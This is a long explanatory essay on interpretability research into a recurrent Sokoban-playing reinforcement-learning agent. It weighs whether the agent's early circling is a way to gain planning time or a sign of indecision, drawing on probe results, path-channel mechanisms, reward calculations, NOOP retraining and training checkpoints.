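The corridor levels suggest that if anything triggers circling, it is the lack of a firm plan rather than the difficulty of the level. An agent standing beside a box and an empty target has an obvious next move, so it may settle on a plan almost at once, even though the plan is wrong. This fits both the explanation that the agent paces until it has a plan and the explanation that it circles only when it wavers, since under either one an agent with a settled plan would not circle.

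In the May 2025 version of the paper, Taufeeque and colleagues also use pacing to explain why forced thinking steps improve play. If the network has learned to move in circles and plan while doing so, it can already plan while the board barely changes. It can then do the same during forced pauses, which did not occur in training.

This is plausible, but the agent gets the same practice whenever it keeps planning while walking to its first box. It could therefore learn to use spare time, and later benefit from thinking steps, even if training never favored moving in circles.

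## What happens inside the network during a cycle

The agent should respond to extra time in much the same way whether it circles to gain computation or because it is undecided, so behavior alone can't separate the two explanations, but the hidden state might. If the agent is gaining computation, its plan should be poor when a cycle starts and improve while it walks. In the May 2025 version of their paper, Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by reading the plan at each step of a cycle and comparing it with plans from ordinary play.

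### Reading the plan from the hidden state

They used the box-direction probe, a linear model devised by Bush and colleagues. For each square of the board, the probe uses the hidden state's numbers at that square to predict one of five outcomes: the agent will next push a box off the square up, down, left or right, or it will never push one off. The probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers for each outcome and predicts the outcome with the highest sum. The weights are fixed and are the same for every square.

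A probe this simple can't solve a Sokoban level, so if it predicts pushes that the agent makes many moves later, the network must already have worked most of them out. Bush and colleagues checked this by training the same kind of probe on the board instead of the hidden state, and it did far worse.

The researchers score the probe against what the agent goes on to do. The agent never pushes a box off most squares, so a probe that always answered "no push" would be right almost everywhere. The F1 score avoids this by ignoring squares that the probe correctly leaves blank. Suppose the agent will push boxes off ten squares, and the probe marks eight squares with a direction, six of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its marks that are right, is 6/8, or 75%. Its recall, the share of the real pushes that it finds, is 6/10, or 60%. F1 combines the two:

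2 × 6 / (8 + 10) = 67%

Taken literally, the scoring method in the paper's appendix also gives credit for correctly predicting "no push". F1 would then equal accuracy, and scores as low as the ones below would be almost impossible, so squares with no push presumably don't count.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained the probe on games from the hard levels and tested it on 1,000 medium levels, where it scored 86.4%. A similar probe for the player's movements scored 72.3%.

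The researchers can also use the probe's weights to change the plan. To make a box go right, they shift the hidden state at its square just far enough to raise the total for "right" above a chosen threshold. The agent then pushed the box the new way 49.3% of the time. In 82.5% of cases, at least one of the three alternative directions worked. Some of the failures look sensible, because the agent would have had to push a box against a wall where it could no longer reach a target. In Bush and colleagues' separately trained network, edits to the third layer made the agent push a box along the longer of two routes in 80.6% of attempts, compared with 4.1% for random edits of similar size.

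So the probe reads something the agent uses. But as Taufeeque and colleagues point out, it leaves out the order in which the agent will move the boxes and the player's walk to the next box. A cycle consists almost entirely of walking, so the probe can show whether the plan for the boxes improves during a cycle, but not what causes the cycle.

### Plans inside and outside cycles

The team compared steps inside cycles with steps outside them. They matched the two groups by time, because plans tend to improve as a game goes on and most cycles start early.

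| | In a cycle | Not in a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Hard levels: F1 at the start | 51.1% | 68.1% |
| Hard levels: gain in F1 per step | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Hard levels: growth of the plan per step | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |
| Medium levels: gain in F1 per step | 1.40 points | 0.84 points |

The medium levels are a useful check because the probe's training games came from the hard ones. The margins of error on the medium levels are only 0.06 and 0.04 points, so chance doesn't explain the difference between the averages. The distributions still overlap, and on many single steps a plan outside a cycle improves faster than a plan inside one.

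The starting score is the stronger part of this evidence. The agent tends to circle when its plan poorly predicts what it will end up doing, and the 17-point gap is large. If the agent turned around at random while walking, we would have no reason to expect a gap.

The plan may improve faster during a cycle because it starts out worse and has more room to improve. F1 is 48.9 points short of perfect at the start of a cycle and 31.9 points short outside one. The plan closes about 2.0% of the remaining gap per step in a cycle and about 1.9% outside one, so the different starting points could account for the whole difference in speed. This is compatible with the pacing explanation, which only requires the network to keep planning at its usual rate while the agent walks in circles. But it makes the gain per step weak evidence that anything special happens during a cycle.

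Pushes also distort the comparison. In the example above, suppose the agent makes one of the six pushes that the probe marked correctly. That leaves seven marks, five of them correct, and nine pushes still to come. F1 falls from 67% to 62.5% and the plan gets one square shorter, even though the rest of the plan is the same. The agent hardly ever pushes a box during a cycle, so unless the researchers corrected for this, pushes lower both measures mainly in the comparison group. A fairer test would match plans by their starting score and use only steps without pushes.

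The gains are small for an agent that is supposed to circle until it is ready. At 0.96 points per step, a cycle of four moves on a hard level would raise F1 from 51% to about 55%. Reaching the 68% that the comparison group had at the start would take about 18 moves. This fits poorly with the "eureka moment" that Taufeeque and colleagues describe in their conference slides. The average could still be this low if the agent suddenly finds a route on a few levels while most cycles achieve little, but the team has not shown that this happens.

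The low starting score may also be partly unrelated to planning, because it may include cycles from lost games. The agent fails more than half of the hard levels, and after a fatal mistake it may never push another box. Every push that the probe still finds in the hidden state then counts as wrong, which lowers the score.

Another problem is that the team trained the probe without the first five steps of each game, when most cycles start. The network may store half-formed plans in a way the probe reads badly. Matching by time helps, since both groups come from the same part of the game. But if half-formed plans are more common in cycles, the probe would still do worse there, and part of the rise in F1 could come from the plan getting easier to read.

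F1 measures how well the plan agrees with the agent's later pushes, so it also rises whenever the plan settles, even on a bad route. An undecided agent would start a cycle with a low score, because it is about to change its plan, and the score would rise as it decided. The comparison therefore can't distinguish pacing from indecision any better than forced thinking steps could.

Forced thinking steps give a clearer view of how the plan grows, because the player and the boxes stay still. Bush and colleagues gave their agent five of these steps at the start of 1,000 games and read the plan after each of the 15 extra ticks. The F1 score rose for both the boxes and the player. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same in their network, where the chains of planned pushes leading away from the boxes also got longer. The ResNet also forms a plan that a probe can read, but because it has no memory,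 it does not improve this plan during a game.

### How extra ticks build a plan

Taufeeque and colleagues explain much of this growth in their 2025 study of the network's internals. Each of the network's three layers outputs 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that 59 of them, which they call path channels, store future moves. For example, a high value on a square in a "box down" channel means that a box on that square will move down. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover the moves after that, so the network can store an earlier and a later plan for the same square.

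A circling agent benefits only if it keeps what it worked out on earlier steps. To test how much the network relies on this, the researchers erased what the path channels carried over from the previous move and let the network refill them from the current board. The share of medium levels it solved dropped by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels in the same way reduced it by only 10.5%. Part of the difference arises because there are more path channels, but erasing a random 37 of them still reduced the share by 41.3%.

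The network builds a path from both ends. When it first receives a level, it marks likely moves on the squares next to the boxes and the targets. Kernels, small grids of learned weights that update a square from its neighbors, then extend these marks one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Kernels that continue a path straight have larger weights than those that turn it, so the path usually turns only where it can't go straight. Targets and walls add negative values that stop a path from running past them and can erase the end of a blocked path. Competing directions also suppress one another on each square.

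The level below shows why the number of ticks matters. The player can push the box down three squares and then right three squares, or right first and then down. The two routes are equally long.

```
#######
#@    #
# $   #
#     #
#     #
#    .#
#######
```

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that paths grow by one square per tick from each end, that "down" starts slightly ahead of "right" on the box's square, and that its lead doubles every tick. The real network can extend a path by more than one square per tick.

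| Tick | Planned pushes on each route | "Down" at the box | "Right" at the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First and last | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 2 | First two and last two | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 3 (agent makes its first move) | All six | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 4 | All six | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 5 | "Right" route starts to fade | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 6 (agent makes its second move) | Only the "down" route remains | 1.00 | 0.00 |

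Both routes are complete after three ticks, when the agent has to make its first move, but the network has not yet settled on one. The agent must first step right to push the box down, or first step down to push it right. If it starts on the route that the network then drops, it will have to walk back. If it waits for one step, the network settles on a single route before the agent sets off.

The real network behaved similarly on a level with two equally good routes. Parts of both were visible by the second tick. The network settled the box's direction on the sixth tick, just before its second move, and kept extending the path until the eighth. Its "down" channels reinforce themselves slightly more than its "right" channels, which broke the tie. When the researchers removed the connections that let the two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

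Extra ticks can also correct a plan. In one of Bush and colleagues' examples, during the first three ticks the agent planned to push two boxes onto the same target. One box could reach only that target, and over the fourth and fifth ticks the plan changed to send the other box elsewhere. The agent had to make its first move before this correction. Although a step without a push would have done no harm, a push could have made the level unsolvable.

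The network takes longer to back out of a dead end. On a 20 by 20 board that Taufeeque and colleagues designed, a path growing backward from the target continued past the correct turn and ran into a wall. The negative value from the wall spread back to the junction, where the correct direction replaced the wrong one, and the new path joined the one growing from the box. This took about twelve ticks, or four moves. When the researchers made the negative values at the wall positive, the network planned a route through the wall. In a wider test on 512 levels, the same change stopped nearby parts of the plan from fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. The researchers think the short-term result is lower because negative values there also have other uses, such as choosing between directions.

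A commenter on the forum post by Taufeeque and colleagues asked whether the network uses extra time to plan or just to extract more complex features from the current board, as a deeper network would. The path channels are fairly good evidence of planning. With more ticks, the network adds specific future moves to these channels, removes some of them, and then mostly makes the moves that remain. This doesn't establish whether the network is doing search.

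More time doesn't always lead to a better route, because the network usually keeps the first route that connects a box to a target. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this by starting the network with two partly built routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7. The network chose the longer route when each needed two more squares, but the shorter one when the longer route needed three and the shorter needed two. Short routes normally connect first, so this is a good rule on most levels. Once a route has connected, it suppresses the alternatives, so extra ticks probably help less from then on.

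Bush and colleagues saw something similar when they removed a wall mid-game to open a shorter route. The agent switched to the new route in some games and kept the old one in others. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching for alternatives. This could also explain why their agent rushed on the corridor levels. However, the agent solved most of those levels after a pause, so the network can still replace a route after it has connected.

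These mechanisms don't seem unique to one network. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more from different random starting points and found path channels and similar extension kernels in all of them. Most also showed clear competition between directions. The researchers did not count cycles in these networks, so it is unclear whether networks that build plans this way always circle.

### From an unfinished plan to a harmless step

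Pacing works only if the agent responds to an unfinished plan with a harmless move. The 2025 study covers part of this process by describing how the network turns a plan into a move.

First, the network copies the planned pushes into channels for the player's movements. If a box should go down, for example, it marks "down" on the square above the box, where the player has to stand. It then extends a path between that square and the player. Another group of channels picks out the direction marked on the player's own square, and the small final network turns this into a move. Editing these last channels changed the agent's next move in about 99% of cases.

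The next move therefore depends on what the network has marked on the player's square. If no path has reached that square yet, the agent still has to move, because it has no NOOP action. Taufeeque and colleagues don't explain how it chooses a move then. The choice will usually be harmless, because the player isn't next to a box at the start of most levels, and it can only push a box by stepping into it. So an agent with no usable plan could wander for a few steps even if it had no mechanism for choosing safe moves.

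When the agent is next to a box, the best candidate for what keeps it from pushing is the negative values that the network puts on bad moves. The researchers mention rules of thumb in the short-term channels that help prevent dead ends, and these may be why their edits couldn't make the agent push a box into an unsolvable position against a wall. If the network has ruled out every nearby push, the obvious alternative is to step away. This would protect the agent only from mistakes that the network detects quickly. On the corridor levels, the agent made a fatal push that looked like progress.

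Some evidence also supports indecision as an explanation for the cycles. Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain when the network switches from one box to the next, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes which plan it chooses, regardless of which plan is best. The player moves one square on every step of a cycle, so a step toward one box could switch the plan to another box and make the agent turn around.

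Bush and colleagues found that their network's plans contained far more mistakes about the player's path than about the boxes. Most of the path mistakes were about walking between pushes, and the network almost always corrected them later. If FAR.AI's network is similar, the least reliable part of the plan guides the agent while it circles.

Reading the player's planned path at the first step of each cycle could help distinguish the two explanations. If the path leads to a box and then changes before the agent turns back, the agent was probably undecided. If there is no path to any box, or if the path leads out and back again, the cycle looks more like a pause. Other researchers could do this using Taufeeque and colleagues' published description of every channel.

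### Does the network register that it is circling?

Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a pacing probe to predict, from the hidden state for the whole board, whether the agent is currently in a cycle. Its F1 score was 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for a probe that always predicts a cycle. They consider this difference small and conclude that the network does not represent whether it is in a cycle.

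The score is more than double that of the constant guess, so the hidden state contains some information about cycles, but not much. A probe with precision and recall both at 31% would miss about two thirds of the steps in cycles, and about two thirds of its positive predictions would be wrong.

The test was also hard. The training data again left out the first five steps of each game, so the probe learned mostly from later cycles, which may have different causes. The probe also had to recognize a cycle from its first step, before the agent had returned to any earlier position. A linear probe can also miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form.

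A constant "yes" scores 12.8% only if about 7% of steps are in cycles. Lost games should make up roughly half of all steps on the medium levels, so this share would be much higher if the count included long stretches of circling in lost games. The count therefore probably leaves those stretches out. If it also does so on the hard levels, lost games are less likely to explain why plans score so low at the start of a cycle.

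The pacing probe's poor score is some evidence against a waiting mode that the network switches on when it needs time and off when its plan is ready. The network could instead have learned to keep the player walking until a route to a push is strong enough, without representing "waiting" in its hidden state. An undecided agent wouldn't need to represent waiting either, so the score fits both pacing to gain time and indecision.

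## What waiting costs, and retraining with a cheaper way to wait

Readings of the hidden state fit both pacing and indecision, so they don't show whether training made the agent circle. If it did, the extra computation must have gained more reward than the extra steps lost, at least in some positions. We can estimate the minimum benefit from the reward rules alone.

### The price of a short cycle

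The following example is an illustration. It uses FAR.AI's real rewards and discount, but the level and the odds are made up.

Suppose a level takes 30 moves to solve and the agent has an even chance of solving it. It places three boxes either way, on moves 8, 15 and 22. If it never places the fourth, it plays on until the limit of 120 steps. Each step of delay multiplies a reward or penalty by 0.97, which gives these values at the start of the level:

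- The penalties for n steps add up to 0.1 × (1 − 0.97ⁿ) / 0.03. This is 2.00 for 30 steps and 3.25 for 120.
- The first three boxes are worth 0.97⁷ + 0.97¹⁴ + 0.97²¹ = 1.99.
- The last box and the bonus for finishing are worth 11 × 0.97²⁹ = 4.55.

A solved game is therefore worth 1.99 + 4.55 − 2.00 = 4.54, and a failed one is worth 1.99 − 3.25 = −1.26. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the average is 1.64.

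Now suppose the agent first walks a cycle of six moves. Every box reaches its target six moves later, so a solved game is worth only 3.22 and a failed one −1.59. For the cycle to break even, the new chance of solving the level, q, has to satisfy

q × 3.22 + (1 − q) × (−1.59) = 1.64

This gives q = 67%, so the cycle must raise the chance of success by 17 percentage points. A two-step cycle lowers the two outcomes to 4.07 and −1.38 and must raise the chance by about 5 points.

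Most of the loss from waiting comes from the discount. If the chance of success stays the same, the six-step cycle lowers the average value by 0.82 points, 0.71 from receiving the rewards later and 0.11 from the extra step penalties. Without the discount, a solved game is worth 11 and a failed one −9. The cycle lowers the value of a solved game to 10.4 but doesn't change that of a failed game, which lasts 120 steps anyway. To break even, the cycle then has to raise the chance of success by only 1.5 percentage points.

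The price also depends on how well the agent was doing already:

| Chance of solving without a cycle | Break-even chance after two steps | Break-even chance after six steps | After six steps, no discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.8% | 18.9% | 10.3% |
| 50% | 55.3% | 67.1% | 51.5% |
| 75% | 81.9% | 97.2% | 77.3% |
| 90% | 97.9% | Impossible | 92.8% |

Once the agent has more than a 77% chance of solving the level, a six-step cycle loses reward even if it makes success certain. For a two-step cycle, the cutoff is 92%. When the solution is longer, a cycle has to improve the chance of success somewhat more to break even. If the level takes 50 moves, with the boxes spread out accordingly, a six-step cycle has to raise a 50% chance by about 20 percentage points.

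### Pacing everywhere and pacing selectively

Six thinking steps without penalty raise the agent's success rate on medium levels by 4.7 percentage points on average, far less than the gain needed to offset six moves on every level. Using the agent's real success rates and the example's figures, circling for six moves at the start of every level would lower the average discounted value by about 0.86 points but raise the undiscounted score by about 0.45. The training algorithm uses the discounted value, so it should discourage pacing on every level, even though this would improve the undiscounted score.

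Selective pacing, however, could raise the agent's score. In the example, rescuing a level that the agent would certainly have lost gains 4.48 points, while wasting six moves on a level that it would have solved anyway loses 1.31. The agent therefore breaks even at about 3.4 wasted pauses per rescue. The real agent solved about eleven medium levels without help for each one that six thinking steps rescued, so to break even it would have to be roughly three times as likely to pace on a level that needs the time as on one that doesn't.

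Pacing is less likely to give a net benefit on the kind of level the agent trained on. The fully trained agent solves 99.3% of unfiltered test levels, so pacing could rescue at most one level for every 140 or so that the agent solves anyway. Even with a two-step cycle, which can be wasted about eleven times per rescue, the agent would have to be at least twelve times as likely to pace on levels it would otherwise lose as on levels it would solve anyway. It would need a fairly reliable signal that its plan was likely to fail, and the 2024 and 2025 studies have not identified one.

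Waiting can also help on levels that the agent would have solved anyway. If two steps of waiting prevent a wrong turn that would have wasted four moves, the agent finishes two steps sooner. Forced thinking raised the reward without changing the result on 19% of medium levels, which suggests that such savings are common, though some of them come from the agent skipping the cycles themselves. The agent can be much less selective about short pauses for this purpose, because it only has to detect that it hasn't yet computed where to go.

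### Why a limited agent might rush

The same rewards and penalties can explain why the agent often fails to wait. In the workshop paper, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that it could be optimal for a "bounded rational agent", one that does as well as it can with limited computing power, to be impatient. It may earn more on average by solving most levels quickly and failing a few through haste. The example supports this, because an agent that can't tell which levels need more time should start at once whenever its usual chance of success is high.

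Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) recount in *Finding the Time to Think* that Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, in 1991, defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision minus what the agent loses by computing. By this measure, an agent should think for another step only if the expected improvement exceeds the loss.

Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, worked out when training on reward alone would lead an agent to follow this rule. In their model, the agent has an internal state as well as the game state. At each step it can either act in the game or take a "thought action", which changes only the internal state and earns no reward. They proved that an optimal policy never takes a thought action, which implies that a perfect Sokoban player would never pace. A policy that takes thought actions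 before acting could do better by acting the same way immediately, because each step of delay multiplies the value by the discount factor.

An imperfect agent can still gain by thinking. Hanna and Corrado proved that when a training step replaces an action with a thought, the agent must already be able to play better from the new internal state than from the old one, by enough to make up for the lost step. They illustrate this with a row of ten squares and a goal at one end. The agent walks toward the goal in one internal state and away from it in the other. After one round of improvement, it switches internal states before walking. After four rounds, it thinks first only when it is far from the goal, and after ten it never thinks.

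This fits quite well with a middle range between too little and too much pacing. The Sokoban network plays better once its hidden state contains a good plan, but it is too small to form the right plan immediately on every level. Circling could therefore be the best habit available to the network, although a better player wouldn't need to circle.

The model differs from Sokoban in two ways that affect how much an agent loses by waiting. FAR.AI's network also plans while it walks to its first box, so a cycle helps only if it gains more than the progress the agent could have made during the same computation. Hanna and Corrado also assume that rewards are never negative, because otherwise an agent might think just to put off a penalty. In ordinary Sokoban, waiting by moving doesn't avoid the step penalty. Waiting would reduce the penalty only if the agent could wait in a way that carried a smaller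 one.

One of Hanna and Corrado's experiments comes close to pacing. They first trained a network to wander between two corners of a 5 by 5 grid. On the way, it sometimes output a letter that named the corner it was heading for but had no effect on the grid. They then trained it by reward to visit the two corners in order. The version that could still output letters learned fastest, and used them to switch from heading for one corner to heading for the other. The version without letters also learned, but more slowly. Hanna and Corrado found that its ordinary moves could serve the same purpose as the letters. For example, after two or three steps down, it tended to keep heading for the bottom corner. An agent with no other way to change its internal state can therefore learn to use its moves to do so.

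Muppidi and colleagues show that the benefit of waiting selectively can be large enough for a network to learn when to wait. They took agents that plan by simulating possible futures, froze them, and trained a small extra network to decide how long each agent should plan before its next planned move. In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, the game continued during planning and the agent acted on its first instinct. In timed versions of Hex and Go, the board stayed the same while the agent planned, but planning used up time on its clock, which is closer to Sokoban. Variable planning times beat every fixed planning time in all five games. In the first three, the agents received the same computation per frame whichever planning time they chose, so the improvement came from using it at better moments.

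Muppidi and colleagues used a separate network to decide when to think, and gave it the planner's estimate of how well the game was going. FAR.AI's agent would have to make the same decision with the network that chooses its moves. Reward can teach an agent when to wait, as it did in the five games, but we can't tell from those results whether it taught FAR.AI's agent to do so.

### How training could credit a wait

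An early cycle may help the agent finish a level that it would otherwise have lost, but the reward may come thirty moves later. FAR.AI's training setup collects play in stretches of 20 steps, so the final reward often falls outside the stretch that contains the cycle. When that happens, training has to rely on the network's own estimate of future reward to credit the cycle.

The training algorithm compares the estimate before a move with the reward for the move plus the discounted estimate afterward. At the start of the example, the estimate should be 1.64. A waiting move costs 0.1, so it looks worthwhile only if the next estimate, V, satisfies

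−0.1 + 0.97 × V > 1.64

V must be at least 1.79, a rise of about 0.15 in one step. The algorithm also counts later changes in V, but under FAR.AI's settings each later step counts for less than half as much as the one before. A pause that improves the plan only after ten steps would therefore receive little direct credit, at least until the network learned to assign higher values to the positions in between. This favors short cycles that improve the plan within a few steps.

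For training to reinforce pacing, the reward estimate must respond to improvements in the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues think the network probably computes this estimate by counting the squares marked in its path channels, since the reward depends largely on how many steps remain. But a short complete plan and an unfinished one can both have few marked squares. If the network treated an unfinished plan as a complete one, its estimate would fall as the plan grew. Training can therefore reinforce pacing only if the network distinguishes the two at least some of the time. Researchers could check this by tracking the reward estimate through each recorded cycle.

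They also found that the path markings do not get weaker as a route gets longer, although the agent loses 0.1 points for each step. So if the agent circles only when the benefit outweighs the lost points, it doesn't seem to decide this by adding up the penalties for the steps in its plan. Training would have had to build the trade-off into its habits.

### Giving the agent a cheaper way to wait

In the May 2025 version of the main paper, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at FAR.AI added a NOOP action, which let the agent stand still, and trained new networks with it. The penalty for a move was still 0.1 points, while the penalty for a NOOP was 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1, depending on the network. They trained the networks for 800 million steps, using three random seeds.

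The networks used more NOOPs when the penalty for them was smaller. The total number of steps spent in cycles, counting each NOOP as a one-step cycle, stayed roughly constant.

The rise in NOOPs is weak evidence by itself. Any agent trained on reward should use an action more when the penalty for it is smaller, whatever it uses the action for. Even useless NOOPs would become more common, because training removes mistakes more slowly when they carry a smaller penalty.

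The total is more informative. If the new networks had kept circling as before and added NOOPs, it would have risen as the penalty for NOOPs shrank. It stayed about the same, so circling must have fallen by about as much as NOOPs rose. One seems to replace the other, and both let the network run again while the puzzle stays the same.

The researchers left out cycles that came after the agent had placed its last box. A solved level has none, because the game ends there. In a lost level, the agent may have eighty steps left and nothing to gain from any of them. Moving for eighty steps loses 8 points before discounting, while standing still loses 4 at the lowest NOOP penalty. A well-trained agent would therefore switch to NOOPs for reasons unrelated to planning, a problem Hanna and Corrado avoided by ruling out negative rewards. Long accidental cycles in lost games could also dominate the total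 and hide changes in the early ones. The exclusion misses some of these cycles, because the agent sometimes places another box or two after the level has become unsolvable, but it removes the worst of the distortion.

### How far the retraining result goes

A roughly constant total is a little surprising if the agent weighs the penalty for waiting against the benefit. In the worked example, six NOOPs at 0.05 points each have to raise the chance of success by only 11 percentage points, compared with 17 for six moves, so waiting should become worthwhile on more levels and the total should rise. It may not rise much if most of the benefit comes from the first few steps, as it does with forced thinking steps, because the agent would then wait about as long over a wide range of penalties. With three seeds and a total that is only roughly constant, noise could also hide a modest increase.

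Indecision can produce a similar pattern. Suppose the agent leans toward one of two boxes, and one more step of computation will settle which is right. If it stands still, it loses one step. If it sets off toward its favorite, it loses nothing if the guess is right and two steps if it is wrong, because it has to walk back. When NOOPs and moves carry the same penalty, setting off is better if the guess is right more than half the time. With a NOOP penalty of 0.05 points, and ignoring the discount, setting off is better only if the guess is right more than 75% of the time.

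With a smaller penalty for NOOPs, the agent would therefore replace some false starts with NOOPs. Each of these false starts would have added between half a step and one step to the cycle count on average, while a NOOP adds exactly one. The total would rise only slightly, which is hard to distinguish from "roughly constant".

An agent that stands still until its plan has settled, despite a penalty for each step it waits, is doing what the pacing explanation describes. A NOOP (an action that leaves the agent in place) before the first push can't be an abandoned walk to the wrong box. The retrained networks are therefore better evidence than any test on the original network that reward can teach an agent to use extra steps to gain computation time. They are weaker evidence about the original network's cycles, some of which may have been failed guesses that an agent with a NOOP would have avoided.

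The networks are another weakness. They trained for only 40% as long as the original agent and solved between 60% and 70% of levels. The original agent solved 66.6% of medium levels after 500 million steps and 70.4% after a billion. If the team tested the new networks on the same levels, the best were about as good as the original at a similar stage and the worst were clearly behind. The team does not report the success rate for each NOOP penalty. A weaker network probably wanders more by mistake, so if the success rate varied with the penalty, extra mistakes could have offset a change in useful waiting and kept the total constant.

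Changing the discount factor would be a stronger test, because discounting accounts for most of the reward lost by waiting in the example. The team left it at 0.97. At 0.99, a six-step cycle would need to raise a 50% chance of solving the level by only about 5 percentage points to be worthwhile. If the agent circles because the extra computation time gains more reward than it loses, networks trained at 0.99 should circle noticeably more, whether or not they have a NOOP.

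### The ResNet and the cost of a useless cycle

The ResNet, which has no memory and almost never makes a cycle, is a useful contrast because it also plays well. When Guez and colleagues compared seven kinds of network on unfiltered levels in 2019, a large ResNet came second, solving 96% after a billion training steps, compared with 99% for DRC(3,3).

The ResNet can get stuck in a cycle, so it loses many more points by cycling than DRC(3,3) does. In the worked example, solving the level scores 4.54 points, while circling until time runs out scores −3.25, a loss of about 7.8. DRC(3,3) loses about 0.47 points when it makes a two-step cycle on a level it goes on to solve.

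The ResNet can escape the trap during training, because it picks its moves at random according to their probabilities. Suppose it is on one of two neighboring squares, and on each it has a 90% chance of stepping to the other. It will take about ten steps on average to break out. If it then solves the level, it loses about 2.1 points from a ten-step delay, more than four times what DRC(3,3) loses from a two-step cycle. Each time the ResNet returns to the square, it also sees the same image and makes the same bad choice, so it learns the same thing again.

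The effect of training on cycles that lose only half a point is much less clear. At the estimated rate of 0.27 cycles per medium level, two-step cycles that served no purpose would lower the average value by about 0.13 points, around 3% of the agent's score on a solved level in the example. The same network still fails about a quarter of medium levels, and each avoidable failure loses more than ten times as many points as a short cycle. Training may reduce these larger mistakes without ever eliminating the short cycles.

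Because of the discount, a useless cycle also loses the agent the least reward at the start of a level. A two-step cycle loses about 0.47 points before the first move, but about 0.64 with ten moves left and only the last box to place, because the large reward for finishing is closer. Training should therefore leave slightly more of these mistakes at the start, where most of the agent's cycles occur, though the difference in lost reward is too small to explain the whole pattern.

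A better comparison would keep the network's memory and remove only the need to wait. Researchers could give DRC(3,3) six free thinking steps at the start of every training level, then take them away after training and see whether the early cycles return. Both explanations predict fewer cycles while the free steps are available. If the agent circles to gain time, training should do little to reinforce the circling, and an agent that had never needed to pace would have to learn to do so once the free steps were gone. If the cycles are mistakes that carry little penalty and that a settled plan prevents, they should return at the old rate when the free steps are taken away.

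## When in training the behavior appears

The cycle counts described so far come from fully trained networks, so they don't show how pacing developed. Taufeeque and colleagues also saved copies of their network, called checkpoints, during training and measured how much thinking steps helped at each stage. These measurements are the closest thing available to a history of pacing.

### Thinking steps help from early on

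At each checkpoint, the team compared the share of levels the network solved with eight thinking steps and with none. The difference between the two, called the planning effect, was already strong after 70 million of the roughly two billion training steps. It grew a little until about 200 million steps, then held steady or rose on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones.

Seventy million steps is about 3.5% of the two-billion-step training run. Depending on how long the early games lasted, the agent had played between 0.7 and 2 million games by then, or roughly one or two for each of its 900,000 training levels. In FAR.AI's summary, Taufeeque and colleagues write that the network "gradually learned to plan ahead" over the full run, but within the first tenth of training it learned to benefit from extra time. The smaller network, DRC(1,1), shows a similar planning effect during training.

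The success rates without thinking steps give a sense of how good the agent was at each stage:

| Training steps | DRC(3,3), unfiltered | DRC(3,3), medium | ResNet, unfiltered | ResNet, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 95.4% | 47.9% | 87.8% | 18.6% |
| 500 million | 97.9% | 66.6% | 93.1% | 39.7% |
| 1 billion | 99.2% | 70.4% | 95.4% | 50.0% |
| 2 billion | 99.3% | 76.6% | 97.9% | 59.4% |

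By 100 million steps, the agent already solved most ordinary levels. Most of its later improvement came on harder ones.

These figures come from one training run of each network. The team trained each network five times from different random starting points, and success varied widely during training, so a small rise or dip in the planning effect could be noise.

### Why the benefit shrinks on medium levels

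Taufeeque and colleagues hypothesize two reasons for the fade, which they did not test separately. The network may need less thinking time as its rules of thumb improve and make the levels easier. It may also learn when to pace, so a forced pause adds less to the time it already gains by pacing. If the second reason is right, the fade is an indirect sign that the network is learning to pace.

Part of the fade probably occurs simply because a better agent has fewer failures left to fix. At the end of training, six thinking steps reduce the agent's failures on medium levels by about a fifth. If they had cut failures by the same fraction throughout training, the planning effect would have been 10.5 points at 100 million steps, 6.7 at 500 million, 5.9 at a billion and 4.7 at the end. The effect would have more than halved even if the agent had learned nothing about when to pace. Dividing the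 measured effect by the failure rate at each checkpoint would remove this part of the fade, and pacing could then explain some of any remaining decline.

The hard levels fit this simpler account well. The finished network solves 42.8% of them, close to the 47.9% of medium levels it solved at 100 million steps. Thinking steps may help most when the agent solves about half the levels, because it can form useful plans but still has many failures to fix. The agent would then reach the same stage on hard levels as on medium ones, but later in training.

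The results on hard levels fit less well with the idea that the agent has learned to take its own time. Such an agent should also need forced pauses less on hard levels, where it has the most to gain from waiting. Perhaps it doesn't recognize those levels or doesn't pace for long enough on them, but then the explanation for the declining benefit of forced pauses on medium levels relies on a skill that fails where it would be most useful.

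### Did the agent wander more or less over time?

FAR.AI has not published a count of cycles at successive checkpoints, so it is unknown when in training pacing first appears. Taufeeque and colleagues write in the May 2025 version of the paper that the behavior "is discovered during training", and they state in their conference slides that the network learned its planning ability through reinforcement learning. The main support for the first statement is the retraining with NOOPs, which is evidence about whether reward favors waiting but doesn't show when the original agent began pacing.

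The paper's average scores, combined with the success rates, give a rough estimate of how long solved games were, because a solved game earns 14 points minus 0.1 for each step. On unfiltered test levels, DRC(3,3) averaged 9.58 points at 100 million steps, 10.21 at 500 million, 10.47 at a billion and 10.52 at the end of training. If failed games ran for 120 steps with two or three boxes in place, solved games took about 35.0, 33.7, 33.7 and 33.4 steps at those four points.

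Solved games therefore got shorter, even though the later network also solved levels that had been too hard for the earlier one. If the agent was meanwhile learning to pace on ordinary levels, it must have saved more steps elsewhere than pacing added. This is quite possible, because a four-step cycle on one level in ten adds only 0.4 steps to the average. The estimate doesn't work on medium levels, because the agent fails so many of them that the result depends heavily on how many boxes it places in failed games.

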